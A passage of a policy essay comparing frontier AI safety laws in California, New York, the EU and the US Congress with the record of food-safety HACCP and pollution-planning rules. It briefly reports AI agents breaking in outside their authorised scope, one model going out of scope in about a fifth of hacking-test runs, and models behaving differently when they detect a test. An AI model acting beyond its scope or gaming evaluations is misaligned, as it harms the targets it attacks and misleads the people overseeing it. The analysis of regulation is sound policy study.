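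New York's law differs from California's mainly in who administers it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York developers could face more demanding duties than Californian ones under nearly the same statute if the office's rules specify what a competent framework contains, but the difference will be small if the rules cover only forms and filing procedures.

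### Europe's duty to reduce the risk

The EU AI Act depends less on its compute threshold. The provider of a model above 10²⁵ floating-point operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results, training data and number of users. It can therefore correct the threshold's errors in either direction, but each correction requires it to make a judgement and defend it.

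The definition of the hazard is broad too. A "systemic risk" is one specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

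Article 55 of the Act requires providers of such models to test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep adequate cybersecurity. It doesn't order them to write a plan. That comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code agrees to write a safety framework and to take each model through a sequence much like the one in a food plant:

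1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company must also search for others.
2. Analyse each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence.
3. Compare the result with acceptance criteria that the company has written in advance, allowing a safety margin.
4. Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, add safeguards and repeat the analysis, or hold the model back.
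5. Report the reasoning and the results to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

The company writes its own acceptance criteria, just as a meat plant writes its own critical limits. But the AI Office receives the framework without redactions, and the Commission can ask for more information, test the model, order further mitigation, and restrict or recall the model. A weak plan is a legal problem in Europe because the law requires the company to mitigate the risk, and following its own plan isn't enough to meet that duty.

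The Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign can skip the Code's sequence of steps, but it must still satisfy Article 55, which includes managing the risk, and show the Commission that its alternative way of complying is adequate.

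The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can impose fines from August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, which is large enough to affect a decision about delaying a release.

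Incident reporting is a weak point even here. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An AI agent that hacks a company but does little damage might not qualify. The Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches and sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of shared software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. It recommends interpreting the definition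 of a serious incident in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most developed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, and in July they replaced its frontier AI provisions with the FRONTIER Act. The bill, H.R. 9925, has five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

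| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Write, follow and publish a framework; register; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
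| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework is adequate |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, welcomes the spending test and estimates that the top tier would contain roughly five companies. The June draft measured size by revenue alone, so a laboratory funded by investors and with no sales could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the bill. The lowest tier now has no revenue test, but the upper tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would therefore have to describe its models and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework.

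A stranger defect is that the bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. An Under Secretary who agreed with Anthropic that the right number is now 10²⁵ could not adopt it.

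The list of catastrophic risks closely follows California's, including the thresholds of 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. It adds help with cyber weapons and replaces California's "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available". Neither list includes large-scale manipulation or AI-driven AI research.

The FRONTIER Act is considerably stricter than SB 53 on incidents. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Anthropic's July break-ins might well have qualified, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A lawyer could argue that an agent that attacked the wrong target because its testers had misconfigured the network was still under its developer's control.

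### Auditors, verifiers and emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, a yearly auditor checks whether a large developer followed its framework. A developer can follow a bad framework perfectly, just as a meat plant's staff can follow a bad plan, so a separate licensed verifier checks whether the framework is good enough. Only a very large developer must hire a verifier. The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days of the law's passage and review them each year. These requirements could be demanding or could amount to a list of headings.

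The verifier's test is whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In the simplest reading, a model with benefits B, and a probability p of a disaster that does harm H, is acceptable if

B > p × H.

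Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of disaster is below 2%. If the expected benefits rise to $100 billion, the threshold rises to 10%. The standard permits more risk for more useful models, and a verifier can't measure either the probability or the benefits with much confidence. The bill doesn't require this arithmetic, and a verifier could insist on a more cautious method, but a developer that disliked the result could point to the wording of the statute.

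A verifier must report at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on that response. The government receives the exchange within 30 days of the original report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy. The bill does not list refusing to make the corrections among the violations it penalises, but the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. If those rules are narrow, a very large developer could answer every report on time, reject every recommended correction, and leave its framework unchanged.

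Other parts of the bill are stronger. Each ordinary violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. For a company at the top tier's revenue threshold, that is a bit more than a fifth of average daily revenue, and a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. Verifiers would also have a reason to be strict, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

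According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's release, internal use or development if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, and breaking one wilfully is a crime.

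This power would also restrain the government. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order with written reasons. The bill still leaves a large gap between a verifier finding a framework inadequate and the Secretary being able to call a danger imminent.

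### What each law fixes and what it leaves to the firm

| Duty | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a plan | Large developers | Companies that sign the Code | Large developers |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes, and the Act separately requires mitigation | Yes |
| Publish it | Yes, with redactions | To the AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes, with redactions |
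| Report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Submit to outside checks | No | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly audit; a verifier for the largest |
| Meet a set safety limit | No | The firm's own acceptance criteria | No number; benefits must outweigh risk |
| Who can reject a plan | Nobody | The Commission | The government, if it breaks the minimum requirements; a verifier can only criticise it |

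New York's law matches California's on most of these rows, except that it has a shorter reporting deadline and a rulemaking office. Each of these regimes requires a firm to carry out its plan, not just publish it, so the main remaining difference is who judges whether the plan is good enough.

The laws differ less in how they use categories.

| Law | Who must comply | Which hazards count | When stronger safeguards are due |
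|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Fixed: 10²⁶ operations, then $500 million revenue | Fixed list | The firm's thresholds |
| RAISE Act | Fixed: the same numbers | Largely California's list | The firm's thresholds |
| EU AI Act and Code | 10²⁵ operations, with exemptions and additions | Four named risks and an open search | The firm's criteria, subject to the Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Fixed: 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | Fixed list | The firm's thresholds, subject to minimum requirements |

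Only the EU lets officials cover a model that falls below its numerical threshold, and only the EU requires developers to look for unlisted hazards. The American laws fix the definitions of coverage and hazard, and let the firm decide when its safeguards must become stronger. Fixing the definition in law is reasonable for coverage but harder to defend for hazards, because a developer can extend its own search as it learns, while a legislature must amend the law.

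More also depends on individual models than the tables show. A company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer under SB 53, but its framework has to cover only its frontier models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that threshold, so Anthropic can choose whether to include them.

### Other plans before Congress

Senate negotiators took a different approach in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It belongs with liability and other macro-ends rules because it covers the developer's conduct as a whole and doesn't prescribe a process. A careful plan would be good evidence that a developer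 behaved reasonably, but a court might not decide what was reasonable until after an accident. The power to block a model is meant to deal with danger before an accident happens.

On 19 November, three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties and emergency authority over dangerous models. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Democrat Sara Jacobs, the sponsors also want outside review and a law that adapts as the technology changes. They were still seeking advice on the legislative text. The promise to adapt will mean little until that text specifies who can change the coverage test and whether they can widen or narrow it.

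AI developers have published legislative proposals too, and Anthropic's would use lower thresholds than the FRONTIER Act. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework would apply to models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The spending threshold would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales. The proposal also adds AI-accelerated AI development to the listed risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warns against overly broad powers.

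Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. It also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike the rest of the outline, the wait is a plain category rule, so it needs a definition of "much stronger". The dispute over perplexity suggests that this would be hard to write. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The wait weakens that charge because it would fall on the leading developers, including Anthropic, but a costly testing regime could still suit a company that already does most of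 the tests.

By early December, Congress had enacted none of these proposals, nor the licensing scheme in the MONITOR Act.

### Whether states may ask for more

The fiercest objections to the federal bills concern the state laws they would displace. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would override state laws.

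The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, auditing and verification, or incident reporting. They could keep general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and conditions on their own purchases. The official summary lists the clause's targets as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois, the third state with a frontier AI statute. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI praised the narrower clause in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

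ARI was less satisfied. In its response to the bill, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objects to the override and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since the clause doesn't mention them, but they refer to violations of SB 53's duties, which the federal law would largely displace.

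The sponsors reply that state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government and could receive the non-public reports, an argument Congresswoman Trahan's office (2026) first made in defence of the June draft. If a federal administration lost interest in enforcement, a state could still sue. That is a real safeguard, but it applies only to breaches of the federal standard. California could sue a developer for ignoring its own framework but could not require the developer to adopt a better one.

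The override also makes the one-way threshold more serious. If the FRONTIER Act passed as written and 10²⁶ operations proved too high, the Under Secretary could not lower the number, and a state could not impose its own framework or incident-reporting duties on the models below it. Congress would have to amend the law. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise a federal minimum that states can exceed. That would let a state cover those models sooner, but developers would face different rules in different states.

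## What food safety plans achieved

California's SB 53 is less than a year old and has almost no record to judge, but HACCP has a much longer one. US regulators began enforcing it for seafood in December 1997 and for meat and poultry in January 1998, and later extended it to juice. The evidence on whether required planning works is still thinner than one might expect, given that laboratories can count bacteria and doctors can count illnesses. This is partly because regulators rarely introduced the plans without making other changes at the same time.

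### Before and after the meat and poultry rule

The early figures are encouraging. Coglianese and Lazer report that the Department of Agriculture tested meat for Salmonella before and after HACCP and found reductions of about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. The combined incidence of seven bacterial infections that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks also fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

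Both comparisons are between an earlier and a later period, so they don't separate the effect of HACCP from those of other changes in between. The ban on E. coli O157:H7 in ground beef dates from 1994, and restaurant chains began demanding more of their suppliers after the Jack in the Box outbreak. The illness figures also include infections from eggs, vegetables and other foods that the meat rule didn't cover. The CDC's surveillance network started only in 1996, so it has no data on the earlier trend. If illness had already been falling by 4% a year, that trend alone would have reduced it by more than 18% in five years, and very little of the 23% drop would be due to HACCP.

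The Salmonella figures are closer to what the plants controlled. But the later samples came from compliance tests, which the department had not designed to estimate nationwide contamination. Coglianese and Lazer accept that none of these figures accounts for other causes.

The department could have produced better evidence by using its staggered rollout. It applied HACCP to large plants in 1998, small ones in 1999 and very small ones in 2000, so it could have used small plants as a comparison group for large ones in 1998. The comparison would have been imperfect, since large and small plants differ in many ways, but it would have removed any trend that affected both.

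### Juice, with a comparison group

In 1996, juice contaminated with E. coli O157:H7 caused an outbreak, and the producer later agreed to pay a record $1.5 million fine over it, according to Buzby and Crutchfield. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most foods other than meat, proposed HACCP for juice in 1998 and issued the final rule in January 2001. The last group of processors had to comply by January 2004, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Juice HACCP Approaches a Milestone*.

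Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP* Rule, used CDC data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in juice illnesses with the change in a group that the rule did not affect:

effect = (juice after − juice before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose juice illnesses fell from 700 a year to 150 while illnesses in the comparison group fell by 60. The estimated effect would be 550 − 60, or 490 fewer illnesses a year. Minor and Parrett actually estimate between 462 and 508 fewer a year and conclude that the benefits compare favourably with the rule's estimated cost.

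This is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after figure. It still assumes that, without the rule, juice illnesses would have followed the same trend as the comparison group. That assumption is shaky because juice illnesses come in bursts. A single outbreak from unpasteurised orange juice made several hundred people ill in 1999. One or two unlucky years before the rule could therefore explain much of the apparent improvement.

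Even if the estimate is right, planning may not be the cause. The juice rule included what Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* calls a 5-log performance standard, which required processors to cut the number of dangerous microbes by a factor of 100,000. Pasteurisation can do this, so a processor with a working pasteuriser would have made much safer juice than before, even if its hazard analysis was careless. The FDA had also proposed warning labels for juice in the same month that it proposed HACCP, which gave producers another reason to treat their juice. Minor and Parrett's result therefore supports combining planning with a fixed minimum standard.

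### Seafood plants and the threat of inspection

Seafood HACCP had no comparable industry-wide limit on bacteria, so it might seem a cleaner test of planning. In *Was It Something I Ate?* (2005), a working paper published in revised form in 2008, Anna Alberini and three colleagues examined its first four years using records of 14,255 inspections at 4,443 American plants. Inspectors checked whether each plant met its HACCP duties and older sanitation rules, such as those on clean surfaces and safe water.

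The researchers first estimated how likely an inspection was at any moment, given the type of plant and the time since the last visit. They then found that plants facing a higher likelihood of inspection broke fewer sanitation rules, but the working paper found no statistically significant effect on compliance with HACCP. *Seafood Safety Regulations* (2012), a University of Maryland brief on the published study, reports that a greater likelihood of inspection seemed to reduce HACCP compliance.

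The share of covered plants with a written plan rose from 65% in the first year to 82% in the third. The share of inspections that found a HACCP violation fell from 54% in 1998 to 41% in 2001, but once Alberini and colleagues allowed for differences among plants, they found little evidence of a trend. A plant that had violated HACCP at one inspection was 12 percentage points more likely to violate it at the next. Plants that had complied with HACCP did not later keep cleaner premises, although the FDA had expected the HACCP and sanitation programmes to reinforce each other.

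Weak enforcement may explain some of this. The average gap between visits was 610 days, and inspectors took longer than usual to return to plants that lacked a required plan. The study also covers a period when firms and inspectors were still learning the system. Its biggest limitation is that it can't show whether seafood became safer, because it measures compliance and has no data on bacteria in the fish or on plants before HACCP.

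The illness data give some reason for doubt. Alberini and colleagues cite CDC figures showing that infections from bacteria associated with seafood rose after 2000, while those from bacteria associated with meat, dairy products and eggs fell. *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, published by the Mercatus Center, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, says illnesses from oysters had virtually doubled by 2011. It attributes the increase to HACCP's dependence on control points, since a plant that sells oysters raw has no cooking step to kill the bacteria. That is a fair criticism of the plan's design, but the increase is weaker evidence against HACCP, because some of the bacteria multiply in warm seawater and there is no figure for how many people would have fallen ill without it.

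### Buyers, publicity and limits on contamination

Meat and poultry plants had reasons to improve safety besides the duty to plan. Michael Ollinger, an economist at the Department of Agriculture, and two colleagues surveyed the plants for *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (2004). They found that between 1996 and 2000 the industry spent about $380 million a year, plus $570 million on long-term investments, to comply with the 1996 rule. It also spent $360 million on safety investments that the rule did not require, which presumably contributed to some of the fall in Salmonella.

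Demanding buyers help to explain why some plants with food safety plans control Salmonella better than others. The federal school lunch programme rejects ground beef if a sample contains Salmonella. In a 2014 study of its suppliers, Ollinger, Guthrie and Bovay found that plants selling to the programme generally did better on the US Department of Agriculture's Salmonella tests than other plants. Every plant in the comparison had to have a HACCP plan, so having a plan can't explain the difference. But cleaner plants may be more willing to bid for these contracts, so the programme may partly have selected good plants instead of improving them. The same doubt applies to Poultrymed's *Food Safety Certifications in Poultry*, which links private certification to lower Salmonella rates but reports inconsistent results for Campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

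Public disclosure seems to have helped too. In 2006, the department began grading chicken slaughter plants on their Salmonella tests and warned that it might publish the results. It started naming the weaker plants in 2008. The plants had already been under HACCP for years when the share of positive samples from chicken carcasses fell from about 16% in 2005 to about 7% in 2008. *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* (Ollinger and Bovay, 2020) attributes part of the improvement to disclosure. The department was also paying more attention to the worst plants at the time, so disclosure probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

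New Zealand provides the most striking evidence that limits on contamination can reduce illness. Its poultry processors already had to run risk management programmes when the government and the industry introduced closer monitoring, new controls and mandatory targets for Campylobacter in 2007 and 2008. *Marked Campylobacteriosis Decline after Interventions Aimed at Poultry, New Zealand* (Sears et al., 2011) shows that reported cases fell from an average of 353.8 per 100,000 people a year between 2002 and 2006 to 161.5 in 2008, a drop of 54%. Hospital admissions fell by a similar proportion, so the drop was not just a change in reporting.

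The researchers had no untreated country for comparison, so they matched the genetic types of bacteria in patients with those in poultry and other sources, and estimated that cases from poultry had fallen by 74%. This evidence is almost as useful as a comparison country, because a general improvement in hygiene would not have concentrated the decline so heavily in one food. The study can't separate the effects of the mandatory targets from those of the voluntary measures, but planning alone had not produced this decline in the years before.

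### Supreme Beef v. USDA

Besides requiring a plan, the 1996 American rule set a limit on contamination. If a plant failed three series of Salmonella tests, the Department of Agriculture treated its HACCP system as inadequate and could withdraw its inspectors, without whom a meat plant can't legally operate.

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, failed all three series of Salmonella tests. The limit for ground beef was 7.5% of samples testing positive, and 47% of the company's samples did in the first series. When the US Department of Agriculture moved to withdraw its inspectors, the company sued, and in December 2001 a federal appeals court ruled for the company.

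The department had relied on its power to act against insanitary conditions inside a plant. The court held that the Salmonella standard went beyond that power because, as Coglianese and Lazer explain, it partly measured contamination already on the meat when it arrived at the plant. The court also reasoned that cooking makes meat with Salmonella safe. Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, calls this a "comfortable fiction" in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*.

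The court had identified a real difficulty. One grinder might buy beef with a 9% contamination rate and add no contamination, while another buys beef at 1% and raises the rate to 6% with dirty equipment. A 7.5% limit would fail the clean plant and pass the dirty one. But the second plant's beef would still be safer to eat. The limit would also give the first plant a reason to find better suppliers, and choosing suppliers is one of a plant's most important safety decisions.

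The ruling left HACCP in place, and the department could keep testing and treat a bad result as a reason to examine the plant's plan. But it could no longer shut down a grinder on the test results alone. The plans therefore lost their strongest outside check less than four years after the first meat plants had to adopt them.

### Salmonella in raw poultry up to 2026

The weakness of the remaining standards is clearest in poultry. The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) estimates that chicken causes about 125,000 Salmonella illnesses a year and turkey almost 43,000, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *USDA Withdraws Proposed Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products*. FSIS sets a maximum share of positive samples for each type of product and sorts plants into categories by performance. The National Chicken Council (NCC, 2026), an industry group, notes that FSIS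 last updated these standards in 2016.

The standards have worked by the measure FSIS uses, the share of chicken samples with Salmonella. Marler writes that this share fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021, while the rate of human illness did not change. Henderson (2026), in *Support for USDA-FSIS’ Withdrawn Regulatory Framework for Salmonella in Poultry*, also reports that lower contamination has not led to less illness.

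Part of the explanation is that the standards count a sample as positive whether it contains a few bacteria or many. Suppose one plant has Salmonella in 10% of its samples, at one cell per gram, and another has it in 5%, at 1,000 cells per gram. The second plant gets the better score, although its chicken carries 500 times as many bacteria on average. Some types of Salmonella also make people ill more readily than others. FSIS accepted both points in its *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry* and planned to move towards tests that measure the amount of Salmonella.

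The flat illness rate is weaker evidence against the standards than it looks. According to Marler, poultry causes about a quarter of foodborne Salmonella cases, so even if halving contamination had halved those cases, the total would have fallen by only about an eighth. Newer laboratory tests detect more infections, which could have hidden a drop of that size, and the pandemic disrupted medical testing at the end of the period.

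FSIS tried to replace the old measure in August 2024. Its proposed framework would have barred companies from selling raw chicken or turkey products that contained more than 10 colony-forming units (roughly, living bacteria) of Salmonella per gram, or any detectable amount of certain dangerous types. An earlier version would also have addressed contamination on arrival. FSIS's *Requiring incoming flocks be tested for Salmonella before entering an establishment* describes how the agency was considering whether every plant's hazard analysis had to treat Salmonella on incoming birds as reasonably likely. Plants would then have had to manage the problem from Supreme Beef in their own plans.

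FSIS withdrew the framework in April 2025 after receiving more than 7,000 comments. *FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework* (Super, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that its legal authority to set such standards was among the most disputed issues. More than 23 years after Supreme Beef, it was still disputed whether the department could set a binding limit on Salmonella in raw meat.

A narrower limit is also on hold. In April 2024, FSIS decided to ban raw breaded and stuffed chicken products with one or more colony-forming units of Salmonella per gram, because these products cause a disproportionate share of outbreaks. In December 2025, it indefinitely delayed the testing that would have enforced the ban, saying that the available methods gave false positives. Michael Hansen of the advocacy group Consumer Reports replied that FSIS already had a method validated for that limit. In June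 2026, the group asked USDA for its evidence against methods the department had previously approved, according to *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing* (Beach, 2026).

That month FSIS also announced a voluntary pilot. A poultry plant can join by measuring Salmonella at several places on its production line, or by including a control point for Salmonella in its HACCP plan and validating it. According to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026), validation requires scientific support for the control and a demonstration that it works in that plant. FSIS offers this as an option, so thirty years after the HACCP rule, a raw poultry plant can evidently operate without a validated critical control point for the bacterium that prompted much of the rule.

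In return, FSIS will judge participants on as little as 13 weeks of results instead of 52, according to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies* (2026). If a plant cleans up, its score will improve sooner, but chance will affect the score more. Suppose a standard allows two positives in 13 weekly samples or eight in 52. A plant with a true contamination rate of 10% has about a 13% chance of failing over 13 weeks and a 7% chance over 52. Participants can also apply to test less often, and Marler objects that FSIS may stop publishing their categories. If it does, it will give up publicity, one of the few pressures that seem to have worked, in exchange for better data.

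### The cost to small plants

Much of the cost of a plan doesn't depend on how much food a plant makes. If a plan costs $20,000 a year to maintain, a plant that sells 200,000 pounds of meat a year pays ten cents a pound, while one that sells 200 million pounds pays a hundredth of a cent. This is a widespread problem for HACCP because most of the plants FSIS inspects are small or very small. Most seafood processors are also small firms, and the National Academies note that their number complicated compliance with the seafood rule.

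In 2015, the FDA extended hazard analysis and preventive controls to most other foods. The FDA calculated that the rule for human food would have to prevent about 157,000 illnesses a year, or 17% of those it considered relevant, to justify an annual cost of about $382 million. This is a break-even figure, not evidence that the rule prevented any illnesses. American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* reports that the rule for animal food could cost a single business as much as $34,000, and that the government expected firms with fewer than 20 employees to bear significant costs.

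Small businesses face difficulties besides money. In *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses* (2005), Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp found that many owners of small British businesses believed they complied with the law if they had done whatever the inspector asked for at the last visit. They didn't look for hazards between visits, because they lacked the knowledge and saw it as the inspector's job. Specific instructions, with an explanation, worked better for them than a duty to analyse their own risks. This may also help to explain the seafood results, since the prospect of an inspection can make a manager clean the floor without giving them any knowledge of microbiology.

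Britain's food regulator responded with a ready-made pack of standard safety methods and a diary for small caterers to fill in. The pack is a sensible compromise, but it turns a management rule back into something close to a list of prescribed steps.

Small size doesn't always mean poor compliance. In the American seafood data, plants with annual sales between $500,000 and $25 million were more likely to violate HACCP than plants with sales below $25,000. The smallest plants may have had simpler operations with fewer hazards to miss. Frontier developers have the money and technical staff that Fairman and Yapp's businesses lacked, so the compliance problems of those businesses are a poor reason to expect frontier developers to fail.

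### Checking an AI plan against results

Food regulators can check whether safety plans work by measuring results, because contamination is common. In 2022, FSIS found Salmonella in 24.2% of its samples of ground and similarly processed chicken. If a plant with that rate halved it, positives would fall from about 48 in 200 samples to about 24 in the next 200, a drop unlikely to be due to chance.

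Some AI failures are frequent enough to measure in the same way. Claude Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. A regulator could require developers to run a shared set of agent tests before and after introducing a new safeguard and to report both failure rates. Coglianese and Crum caution that performance tests are harder to apply to general-purpose AI because people use it in so many ways, so a good score would support the plan only for tasks like those tested. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, a problem that chicken plants don't have.

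The poultry record also shows why the tests should measure how serious each failure was, even though that requires some judgement. A simple count of out-of-scope actions would treat an unnecessary web form and a break-in at a hospital as equal, just as a presence test doesn't distinguish one bacterium from 1,000. A developer could halve the count by eliminating only harmless cases.

A regulator will have almost no catastrophes to count. Suppose each of seven developers has a 1% chance a year of causing one, and good planning would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 50% without the plans and about 70% with them, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the law worked. If the same laws covered nearly every frontier developer at once, there would also be no comparison group like the one for juice.

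## What chemical safety and pollution plans achieved

Pollution planning laws offer a better comparison group than most food rules because only some American states adopted them. During the 1990s, 14 states began to require factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and develop goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States and compared those under the laws with the rest.

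Plants required to plan reduced their toxic releases by more pounds than other plants did. They were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by switching to a less toxic solvent. A fixed standard for killing microbes may explain most of the juice rule's effect, but no such standard explains these results, because the planning requirement itself set no limit on releases and prescribed no equipment.

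The states adopted their laws at different times, which helps to rule out other causes. Suppose one state passes its law in 1991 and another in 1994. If releases start falling faster in the first state in 1991 and in the second only in 1994, a recession or a new federal rule is an unlikely explanation, because either would have affected both states at once. But states chose whether to adopt these laws, and a state whose voters worry about pollution may also inspect factories more often or pay for advice on cleaner methods. If it increased those efforts around the time it passed its law, the estimated effect of planning would include their effect too.

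The emissions data are also open to doubt. They come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories report their own figures, which may be estimates. A factory that studies its processes for the first time may discover that its old estimate was wrong, so a planning law can change the reported number without changing the amount released. The comparison group doesn't remove this error, because only the factories that had to plan would have revised their estimates for that reason. Factories also report a chemical only if they use more than a threshold quantity, so a factory whose use drops just below the threshold seems to have stopped releasing the chemical.

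Even accurate totals can mislead, because a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen. A factory that replaced 10,000 pounds of the irritant with 1,000 pounds of the carcinogen would appear to have improved by 90%.

The effect of planning rules on behaviour may also be difficult to sustain, according to the National Academies' 2018 report on safety rules, which cites Bennear's study among others. Managers deal with the easier problems first, and for some firms the later plans become mere paperwork.

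### Massachusetts, where plants may ignore their plans

The best-known of these state laws is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989. It covers plants in certain industries that have at least ten employees and use large quantities of listed chemicals. They must report their chemical use every year and pay a fee. They must also write a plan every two years and have a state-certified planner approve it, but they don't have to carry it out.

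According to Coglianese and Lazer, the state credits the law at least partly for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 and an 87% fall in toxic emissions. But many New England states without comparable laws also reduced emissions by more than the national average. The region may have been losing its dirtier industries, or its factories may have faced similar pressure from customers and neighbours.

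That comparison weakens the claim about emissions more than the claim about chemical use. *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (Massey, 2010) describes the state's public database of chemical use as unique, so it is hard to tell how use changed in neighbouring states. The 41% is therefore a before-and-after figure with no comparison to other states.

The amount of manufacturing also affects these totals, as Massey's later figures for two groups of plants show.

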